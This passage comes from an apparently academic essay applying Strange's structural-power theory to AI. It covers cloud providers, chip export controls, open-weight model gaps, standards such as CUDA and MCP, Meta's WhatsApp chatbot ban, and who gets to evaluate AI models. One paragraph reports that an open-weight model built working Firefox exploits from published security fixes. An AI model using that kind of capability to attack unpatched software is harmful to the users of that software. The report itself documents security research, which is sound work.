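Tan and Thelen's summary of the model, "collaboration, not domination", fits the strongest partners. Microsoft needed Nvidia's chips more than Nvidia needed Microsoft, and for years Microsoft and OpenAI each had something the other could not easily get elsewhere. The summary overstates the contrast for smaller partners. A provider that can change the plans of hundreds of software firms by announcing a feature has little need to dominate any of them. Strange thought relational accounts would miss this kind of power.

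Customers have some protection because many use more than one cloud provider, including 81 per cent of firms in a survey that Tan and Thelen cite. That makes it easier to move simple work, such as storing files, but a company that has built its operations around one provider's special services would have to rebuild them to switch. Counting a customer's contracts would therefore overstate its options. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, it disrupted Lloyds Bank, the messaging service Signal and the British government's website. The failure was an accident, so it shows how much these organisations depended on Amazon, but it isn't evidence that Amazon used power over them.

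Data centres also make the providers dependent on governments, because a provider cannot move a data centre and its power supply to avoid a rule, the way a platform with few assets can move its legal home. Tan and Thelen think this partly explains why American technology executives, who had often opposed Donald Trump in his first term, courted him in his second. The US government also depends on the providers, because its agencies and armed forces use their clouds. When it wants to deny compute to a foreign customer, it can therefore work through companies with strong reasons to cooperate.

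### Paying for compute in advance

Amazon, Microsoft and Google expected to spend well over $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. They had built their cloud businesses with profits from software, advertising and retail, so they could wait for a return. Amazon's cloud division took nine years to make a profit. Funding a new business with profits from an old one is a way for an advantage in one area to carry over into another, a mechanism Carla Norrlöf could not find in Strange's theory. It fits slightly awkwardly with Strange's own view, though, because she put credit ahead of accumulated profits.

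Credit matters more for the companies that train models, because they need compute long before customers pay for the results. According to Tan and Thelen, OpenAI took in $3 billion in 2024 but spent $7 billion, much of it on training and running its models. One solution is to get both money and compute from the same supplier. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, supplied the compute it needed and was its only cloud provider for several years.

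Another is to promise future payments, as ordinary cloud customers also do. Airbnb, for example, depends on Amazon's cloud to run its service. According to a news report that Tan and Thelen cite, Airbnb's 2020 filings to go public suggested that it could spend at least $1.2 billion with Amazon by 2027.

A contract of this kind lets an AI developer plan beyond what its present income could support. It also gives the supplier a reason to build and a commitment to show its own lenders. In Strange's terms, the people who accept the developer's promise to pay help decide which developers can spend now and pay later. A smaller developer whose promises nobody trusts has to bid for the remaining capacity.

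It is less clear who has power over whom once both sides have signed. The developer must pay even if it finds a cheaper way to train models. But a supplier that has built data centres for one customer would be in serious trouble if that customer failed. As with a country's foreign debts, the size of the obligation does not show which side has more power. A researcher would need to know what each side could do with the data centres, and with its reputation, if the other defaulted.

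### Chips denied to China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export the most powerful accelerators and advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips, and in October 2023 the government restricted those too. In 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again within months. That December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

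Chinese companies also found ways round the rules. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists three: smuggling chips into the country, renting chips in data centres just outside it, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones. According to Parekh, a newsletter writer, Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three in November 2026.

Export controls seem to have had a large effect on hardware inside China. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, trails Nvidia in both the performance of each chip and the number it can make. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the two and estimated that Huawei would produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit its access to what it needs to expand.

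Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, reached a similar conclusion from satellite images. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers, which makes it one of the largest in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

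Renting makes up for part of the shortage. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in *China Bypasses US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026) that Chinese companies' remote use of foreign clouds in 2026 was equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips. It gave a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but the November moves may well have made that forecast out of date.

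A rented chip gives a developer the same options today as a chip in its own building, so a measure such as empowerment would score them equally if its model assumed the rental would continue. But a foreign government or cloud company can end the rental, so a developer that rents to escape a shortage gives that government or company a larger cross-effect on its options. American officials cannot switch off Huawei's chips, although those chips are slower.

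This is probably the clearest effect of the controls on the Chinese industry's structure. They made a domestic supplier more valuable to customers who might otherwise have ignored it. Tan and Thelen note that the controls also strengthened the Chinese government's commitment to technological independence and its support for domestic cloud companies. Those companies are not yet close to succeeding, but if they eventually do, the United States will have helped to end its power over chips by using it.

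### Gallium and rare earths

China also controls chokepoints. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, and in 2024 it banned their export to the United States. Akimitsu reports that the price of gallium outside China then rose sharply.

The higher price was a minor problem for chipmakers. Akimitsu points out that when an input's price rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in its price would add only 0.9 per cent. But a factory that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip at all. Losing a minor but essential input therefore does more harm than paying more for it, unlike in the platform example, where a charge could hurt developers more than a ban did. A researcher who looked only at prices would greatly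 underestimate China's power.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, became the more serious dispute. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets containing them. In October it announced a much wider rule that would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. The rule copied a method from the American chip controls, which also apply to some foreign products made with American technology. China suspended the wider rule for a year after a trade truce that November.

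The timing suggests that the two governments were bargaining with their chokepoints. Manufacturers everywhere routinely needed Chinese refineries, which had given China structural power over them, and the licences turned this into relational power over Washington. The licences did more than offset the chip controls, because a motor manufacturer in Germany could lose its supply of magnets in a dispute over which it had no say.

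China did not get this position mainly from geology. It has 52 per cent of the world's known rare-earth reserves but does 90 per cent of the processing. It has 1.3 per cent of known reserves of cobalt, which is used in batteries, but does 79 per cent of the processing. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived.

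Akimitsu infers that governments could rebuild what companies abandoned, for example by guaranteeing a minimum price. This seems right for gallium, because existing refineries would only need extra equipment. Rare earths are harder, because new mines and refineries take years to build, the obvious substitute magnets are about a tenth as strong, and less than 5 per cent of old magnets are collected for recycling. A country may therefore have an alternative in principle that is useless in the year when it needs one. Option-counting measures can represent this only if the modeller chooses a suitable time horizon.

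### How far behind are open-weight models?

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that its developer sets by training it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model, while anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it without the developer's permission. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so many people treat the gap between them as a test of whether the chip controls work.

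Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this distance in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days since a public closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared.

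Other comparisons give longer gaps:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks that models can complete | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
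| Alexander Barry, Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) dates from September. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated online analysis of 17 tests, covers an earlier generation of models, but its contrast between public and private tests is important. Private tests are more reliable because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. If the same pattern holds today, Raschka's three-month figure understates how far behind open-weight models are.

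In cybersecurity, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months before. A model that far behind may still be good enough for a particular attack. Bogaart and colleagues report that when Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 published security fixes for the Firefox browser, it used them to build working attacks on six recent versions that had not yet received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The same method failed against Google's Chrome.

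These numbers are evidence that the leading companies cannot keep an ability to themselves for long once they have released it. They are weaker evidence about China, because Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was almost twice as far behind as Kimi, though no export control stopped Amazon from buying chips. A company may publish an older or weaker model because it earns more from keeping its best one closed. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is larger.

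Users of an open-weight model still depend on the owners of compute. They can run the model without asking a developer such as Moonshot for access, but a large model needs many accelerators, which most users would have to rent. In Benjamin Cohen's terms, they gain autonomy from the developer but still have little from the cloud provider.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might ask an American model millions of questions and train its own model to give similar answers, which can take much less compute than working out those answers from scratch. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using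 it to build competing models.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributed. Parekh lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as the three American sources that let Chinese developers stay so close behind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits Moonshot with good work on data, algorithms and model design, and with rivalling Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources. It was written in July, when an earlier Kimi model came out. Both explanations could be true, because a skilled team would also get more out of distilled data.

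If distillation is the main reason the gap is only three months, the Chinese developers are keeping close because the American ones build models first and sell access to them. The Chinese developers would fall further behind if that access ended, and they could not use distillation to take the lead. The American companies would then hold power in Strange's knowledge structure. If Moonshot's own research is the main reason, a ban would not widen the gap. Measuring what the two models can do today would give the same result in both cases.

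### What would have happened without the controls

Supporters of the controls can cite China's small share of new compute, and critics can cite the small gap between models. Neither fact is enough to determine what the controls did, because no one can observe how Chinese developers would have fared with unrestricted access to chips.

Comparing the years before and after the October 2022 rules does not isolate their effect well, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later and demand for accelerators then rose everywhere. The United States had also cut Huawei off from TSMC two years before the rules. Some of Huawei's lag behind Nvidia therefore predates the main controls, and some might exist without any controls, since no American rival has caught Nvidia either. American companies might also have bought most of the world's new accelerators without the controls, because they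 had more money to spend.

The evidence from the models is just as ambiguous. With unlimited chips, Moonshot might have matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, or overtaken it. In that case the controls delayed Moonshot by at least two months, even though it appears to have escaped them. But the shortage may also have forced Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, and plentiful chips might have made them careless. Beijing might also have limited purchases of Nvidia's chips anyway, to protect Huawei. Some of these possibilities raise the estimate of the controls' effect and others lower it, and the observed gap of 93 days is compatible with all of them.

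Comparing models can also miss much of the effect of a compute shortage. A developer needs compute to train a strong model, but also to try out ideas that fail and to serve customers. A Chinese laboratory could stay three months behind on tests while running fewer experiments and turning away business. Researchers would need data on prices, waiting times and abandoned projects to detect this, and companies rarely publish such data.

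A better comparison is between Chinese companies that rented large numbers of chips abroad before November 2026 and those that did not. Researchers could follow both groups as the new restrictions take effect. The companies that rented most were probably also the richest, which would bias the result. Because the US government and American companies acted against smuggling, rental and distillation in the same month, researchers could not tell from a widening gap in 2027 which of the three had mattered.

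## Standards, protocols and platform rules for AI

Technical standards matter for structural power even though the bodies that write them can rarely force anyone to use them, because people who have settled on a standard would often lose too much by leaving it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies Strange's theory to AI and lists control of standards and cloud platforms among the sources of structural power. The argument is conceptual, and Herrera does not test it. Individual cases are more informative, because in each we can ask who set the rule, whose options it changed and by how much, and whether those people could leave.

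### Why people stay with a standard

The thousand developers in the worked example kept using one protocol because everybody else used it. Economists call this a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) showed that expectations can then determine which product wins, because buyers choose the network they expect to be large.

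Suppose each user of a standard gets some basic value from it, plus 10 times the share of people who use it. A rival standard's basic value is higher by 4, but switching to it subtracts 2. Someone who switches alone gains 4 in quality but loses 10 in compatibility and 2 from switching, for a net loss of 8. If everyone switched together, each person would gain 2 overall, but nobody has a reason to go first.

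More generally, let q be the rival's advantage in quality, k the cost of switching and b the weight of compatibility. Switching alone pays only if q > b + k, while switching together pays if q > k. Once a share x of users has moved, the others will follow if

x > (b + k − q) / 2b

In the example, this threshold is 8/20, or 40 per cent. If a company paid the first 40 per cent to switch, the rest would follow without being paid, which is one reason large companies give new software away.

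Users can sometimes leave an established standard. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled firms that decide in turn whether to switch to a new standard. If every firm prefers the new standard and knows that the others do too, they all switch. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, they may all keep the old standard even though they would all prefer the new one. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found little good evidence that the QWERTY keyboard, the usual example of a bad standard that survived, was worse than its rival.

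A network effect by itself is governance in Guzzini's sense. It becomes a source of power when someone can change the standard, or decide who may use it, and the others would still lose too much by leaving.

### CUDA

CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006, lets programmers use the company's graphics chips for general calculation. It includes many ready-made routines for the mathematics that AI models need. Nvidia gives it away, but it runs only on Nvidia's chips. Researchers wrote their programs for CUDA, universities taught it, and each new program gave the next researcher another reason to buy an Nvidia chip.

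Nvidia decides which functions CUDA offers and when, and its licence forbids people to reverse-engineer the software's output to translate it for other companies' chips. The rule affects programmers, who would have to rewrite and retest their work to leave CUDA, and rival chipmakers, whose products have less software available at launch. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in graphics chips, offers tools that convert CUDA programs into its own version of the language, but a converted program may run slowly or lack a routine it needs.

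It is hard to say how much CUDA itself contributes to Nvidia's 86 per cent share of accelerators. Nvidia's chips were often the fastest available, so buyers who wanted the best hardware would have chosen them even without CUDA. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need cases in which a rival chip was just as good and buyers still refused it.

The cost of leaving Nvidia also depends heavily on who is leaving. Most AI researchers now write in frameworks such as PyTorch, which can run the same program on different kinds of chips, so an ordinary model may need few changes. Code that specialists have tuned by hand for one chip is harder to move. Google built its own accelerators and the software for them, and Anthropic trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Both companies can pay engineers to convert such code, but a university laboratory usually can't.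 AI systems that write code may make the work much cheaper, which would weaken Nvidia's position even if no one built a better chip.

### An open protocol and its author

The strongest objection to treating standards as a source of power is that many are open. Anyone may read an open standard, build on it without paying, and copy it to make their own version. On this view, an open standard gives everyone more options, and its author less control, than a private system would.

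The Model Context Protocol is a good test of whether measures of an agent's options can detect structural power. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Without a shared protocol, every application needs its own connector for every tool, so ten applications and 100 tools would need 1,000 connectors. With the protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

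OpenAI, Anthropic's direct competitor, adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google said the following month that it would support it too. Neither needed Anthropic's permission. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new body is part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after many shared software projects.

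The transfer had a limited effect on the day-to-day running of the protocol. The foundation's board took charge of budgets and membership, while the project kept control of its technical direction. Under rules the project had published earlier in 2025, seats belonged to individuals, not companies, and the lead maintainers, the two people who had created the protocol at Anthropic, could veto any technical decision.

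Even so, the objection is largely right about this case. Anthropic could not use the protocol to shut out OpenAI, raise a competitor's costs or collect a fee. If the maintainers made a change that mainly helped Anthropic, the other companies could keep using the old version, and they are large enough to bring many users with them. A small developer could also keep a copy of the old version, but would gain little from it if no one else used it. The maintainers' choices therefore still shape what small developers can do.

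An open protocol can also leave a company in control of the platform built on it. OpenAI used the protocol to build the system for adding outside apps to ChatGPT. Any developer can write a compatible app, but OpenAI reviews apps before listing them in its directory. A developer who wants to reach ChatGPT's users therefore depends on OpenAI's approval, which the protocol's open licence does not guarantee.

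### Standards written by committee

Formal standards bodies address the problem of control by publishing drafts, inviting comments and asking national delegations to vote before anyone has to follow a rule. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that employers use to choose staff. It requires suitable training data and effective human oversight, for example, but leaves most of the technical detail to standards written by these bodies.

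Companies may ignore these standards, but once the European Commission has approved one and published a reference to it in the Union's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company that uses its own method has to prove that the method is just as good. This resembles Strange's family with the bicycle, because every option stays open but one becomes much cheaper and safer.

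In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft on quality management, one of the first to reach that stage, went out for public comment in October 2025. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because companies would otherwise have had to comply before they had standards to follow. The committees had no authority to change the law's date, and nothing suggests they wanted to, but their delay gave legislators a strong reason to postpone it.

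Committee work takes years of staff time, which favours large companies over small ones and charities. Its great advantage is that people who will be affected by a rule can object to it in advance, an opportunity that platform owners seldom offer.

### Apple's tracking rule

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people who saw the request refused. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had used data from this tracking to learn who bought something after seeing an advertisement, so that it could show the advertisement to similar people. In early 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

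The effects reached beyond Meta to shops that had no dealings with Apple. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of advertising campaign that online retailers ran on Meta before and after the rule. One kind sought people likely to buy, which required data from outside Meta's apps, and the other sought people likely to click, which Meta could observe itself. The click-through rate of the purchase campaigns fell by more than a third relative to that of the click campaigns. Retailers that had depended heavily on Meta also lost revenue compared with those that had not, and smaller retailers suffered most.

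This is a quasi-experiment, because Apple, not the researchers, decided when the rule would start. It is convincing to the extent that the two kinds of campaign would otherwise have followed the same path. A randomised experiment with over 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram supports the result. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2022) estimate that if Meta delivered advertisements without outside data, the median cost of gaining a customer would rise by 37 per cent, from $43.88 to $60.19.

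Of the evidence on platform rules, these studies come closest to measuring a cross-effect. After April 2021, the retailers could still buy the same advertisements on the same platforms, so a count of their options would have shown no change, even though their customers had become much more expensive to reach.

The retailers could move their spending to search engines or television, but they could not avoid the rule unless they stopped trying to reach iPhone users through apps that relied on tracking. Meta, which had no phone operating system of its own, could not avoid it either.

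Apple had also given its users a choice they had lacked, and many of them valued it. The rule expanded users' options by making advertisers' options less valuable, so it would be wrong to judge it only by what advertisers lost. France's competition authority made a similar distinction when it fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It objected that Apple had put heavier demands on other companies' apps than on its own, but did not object to the aim of protecting privacy.

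### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

Meta was on the other side of such a dispute four years later. Its messaging service, WhatsApp, has an interface that lets businesses connect their own systems and talk to customers. AI companies had used it to offer chatbots that people could message as easily as a friend. Meta had offered its own assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp since October 2024.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to ban AI providers from the interface if AI was the main thing they offered, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". An airline could still use an AI system to answer passengers' questions. PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion* reported that providers not yet on WhatsApp were shut out immediately, while existing ones, including Microsoft's Copilot, had until 15 January 2026.

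The ban reached many people, as WhatsApp has about 148 million users in Brazil. Luzia and Zapia, two companies that offer assistants there, complained to the competition authority, CADE, and said that most of their Brazilian users came through WhatsApp. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026) gives both sides' arguments at length.

Meta replied that the chatbots had their own apps and did not need WhatsApp. It also said that it had never designed the interface for them, and that their traffic had overloaded its systems and contributed to three breakdowns. Meta charges businesses for marketing messages but not for answers to customers, because it expects a business that answers customers to send marketing messages too. Chatbots send little besides answers, so their providers did not pay for the traffic.

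The complaint about payment has some merit, since Meta was carrying growing traffic that its prices were never meant to cover. The technical argument was weaker. Gomes found that Meta had listed the breakdowns without showing that chatbots caused them. Meta had also let the existing chatbots stay for another three months, which would be odd if they urgently endangered the system. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had earlier encouraged AI developers to offer their services within Meta's products.

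The argument that chatbots could simply leave WhatsApp is harder to settle. Luzia and Zapia had their own apps, and Meta offered to let excluded chatbots send an automatic reply for three months telling users where else to find them. But Gomes pointed out that many Brazilian mobile operators do not count WhatsApp towards a customer's data allowance. Someone who moved to a chatbot's own app would start using up that allowance, so the operators' pricing made Meta's platform more costly to leave.

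Nobody has yet published a good measure of how much the chatbots lost. Gomes accepted that CADE might have to review its order if the inquiry found that most people used the chatbots' own apps. The loss probably varied greatly between companies. OpenAI has an app that people look for by name, but a small company that reached nearly all its customers through WhatsApp might not survive without it.

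### A fee in place of a ban

Italy's competition authority acted first and ordered Meta on 22 December 2025 to suspend the new terms there. Meta exempted Italian telephone numbers from the ban, then announced that it would charge providers for their chatbots' use in Italy. Gomes cites press reports of a price of about five euro cents a message. At that rate, a provider whose chatbot sent a user 20 messages a day would owe Meta about €30 a month for that user.

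Meta extended the approach to the rest of the European Union on 4 March 2026, when it readmitted rival assistants for a fee. This formally restored their options, but the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no further details.

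On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. It is an interim measure, which means the Commission has found a likely breach of the law but has not yet proved one. Meta said the Commission was making it give a paid product to OpenAI and other very large companies for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay.

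Brazil reached much the same position less directly. CADE's investigators suspended the ban in January, but a federal court put their order on hold. The court lifted the hold a day before CADE's tribunal upheld the order in March. Meta began charging for chatbots' messages, and in April CADE ruled that the charge broke the order and kept in force a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied.

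Both authorities therefore considered the value of the options, not just their number. In the worked example, too, the charge reduced the value of the options. The regulators did not publish a comparable calculation for WhatsApp, and a lower fee might have covered Meta's costs without driving anyone away. By restoring free access, the regulators avoided having to work out a fair price.

European law also has to choose a point of comparison. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that a dominant company that has never let rivals use its system generally breaks the law only if they cannot do without it. A company that opens its system and then closes it may break the law more easily. Whether a closed platform is lawful can therefore depend on whether it was once open. This gives some protection to people who built a business on an open platform, but it may also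 discourage other companies from opening theirs.

Meta's power over the chatbots was real but limited. It changed the terms for a whole industry with one document, and rivals spent months either without access or paying for it. But three authorities overrode Meta within eight months, which they could do because it has users and revenue in their territories. The Commission, for example, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover for disobeying such an order.

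The outcome is not final, because Meta appealed to the Union's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising the company. One precedent is discouraging for the Commission, which imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001. The court suspended those measures within months, and the Commission later withdrew them.

### Who can test an AI model

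Control over knowledge about AI may matter as much as control over access to it. Governments, customers and journalists rely on tests to learn what a model can do and whether it is safe. The people who design a test decide what counts as harm, and running it requires access to the model. Control over these tests is close to what Haggart and Germain call knowledge-legitimation.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish design authority, the ability to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, money and model access that a test requires. In November 2026 they published an analysis of 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They judged how far the African participants could choose their own tests, run them, publish the results and continue the work.

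| Who held design authority | Who held infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one, not assessed in two |
| Shared | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| Africans | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |
| Africans | None needed, as no models were run | 2 | Over their own analysis only |

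Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this pattern follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The more informative result is that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. Their coding is also open to question. They treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but free computing credits from a cloud company as only partly the evaluator's, even though either funder can decline to renew its support.

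A shortage of hardware does not explain everything. One of the two highly independent projects, run by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of processor time for its main study. A Barcelona-based study of scans from hospitals in five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card. Its African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but none designed or analysed the test.

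Adan and colleagues found a similar division in three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from labelling answers in Kiswahili to writing new tests on fraud and impersonation, but the published reports do not show it running a model in any exercise. Canada has no recorded role in running models either, so national wealth alone cannot explain the division. It is unclear from the documents whether either country wanted to run them.

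This division may affect the results as well as the participants' standing. In the latest exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the expertise to notice errors in Kiswahili, but others had built the scoring tools. Models often perform worse in languages with less training data, so the errors might have occurred under any arrangement, but an institute that controlled the tools could have corrected the errors.

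### Assessors inside the laboratories

Evaluators in rich countries also depend on the companies they examine. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

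OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms are a large improvement on testing a finished product from outside. By the standards of Adan and colleagues, the assessors have considerable design authority and very good access, but the companies still own everything the tests run on. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but their access has a different basis. A bank examiner has a legal right to be there, and the bank cannot choose a different examiner or decide what the examiner may publish. METR's access comes from an agreement with the company it examines. An assessor who expects to need that company's cooperation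 again has some reason to avoid displeasing it, even if the company never asks for a favour.

### A proposal to measure the limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal is an attempt to use meta-power, because it would change the rules under which every leading company competes.

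The proposal needs a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words or word fragments, where p is the probability the model gave to each one that actually came next,

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × the sum of log₂ p)

If the model always gives the right word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. Calculating perplexity takes little computation, and nobody has to judge answers. But the score depends on which text the model has to predict and how the model divides it into fragments, so somebody would have to settle both before setting a meaningful common limit.

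Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that relying on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or planning cyberattacks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

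Kaplan's technical objections are persuasive, but Anthropic is no more neutral than OpenAI, since the limit would bind both. The choice of measure would also affect companies unequally. A company that relied on better text prediction would reach the limit, and have to stop and prove its safeguards, much sooner than one that got most of its progress from reinforcement learning.

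## Firms, governments and AI systems as holders of structural power

The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would bind an unwilling company only if a government enforced them. Researchers disagree about how much authority governments still have over the largest technology companies. A similar question arose in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disagreed over how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

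### Three views of who is in charge

Some researchers think the largest technology companies now have structural power of their own. The economist Cecilia Rikap argues in her book *The Rulers* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rule modern capitalism. According to the summary of the book in Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*, almost every other firm has to pay these three for the knowledge it needs to compete.

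Segal is more cautious in *The AI Balance of Power*. He writes that AI companies could set technical standards before governments regulate, or cut a weaker state off from compute and models in a dispute over taxes, but he gives no example of a company doing either. He also notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The comparison leaves out military research, and a company that outspends a government can't necessarily overrule it.

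Lucía Bosoer, in *Between retreat and return*, accepts that control of the cloud gives companies structural power, but she sees no clear sign of the retreat of the state suggested by the title of Strange's 1996 book. Some of her evidence could support either view. Strange had noticed that companies kept what amounted to embassies in Brussels and Washington. Governments now send diplomats to Silicon Valley, starting with Denmark in 2017. This seems to acknowledge the companies' power, but governments are also trying to depend on them less. Bosoer notes that the United States is under little pressure to do so, because most of the companies are American.

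A third view is that companies and the American government rule together while quarrelling over the terms. *US Big Tech and the US Government*, published by the think tank Common Wealth in August 2026, calls them "frenemies". The government defends the companies abroad. In June 2026, for example, President Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs if the European Union agreed on a common digital tax. In return, the companies make concessions, such as Google's temporary 71 per cent discount on technology for the government. Military revenue cannot be the companies' main reason for cooperating. Microsoft's 153 active Pentagon contracts in the 2025 fiscal year were worth a little over $1.5 billion in total, about half of one per cent of its revenue for a single year.

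The coalition view is hard to refute because it treats cooperation as an alliance and can explain any conflict as a quarrel between allies. It does at least imply that both sides will keep making concessions until one is strong enough to stop making them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these terms or see directly how the military used the model, so the restrictions depended entirely on the contract.

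In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services, which turned a demand on one supplier into a rule for the industry. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

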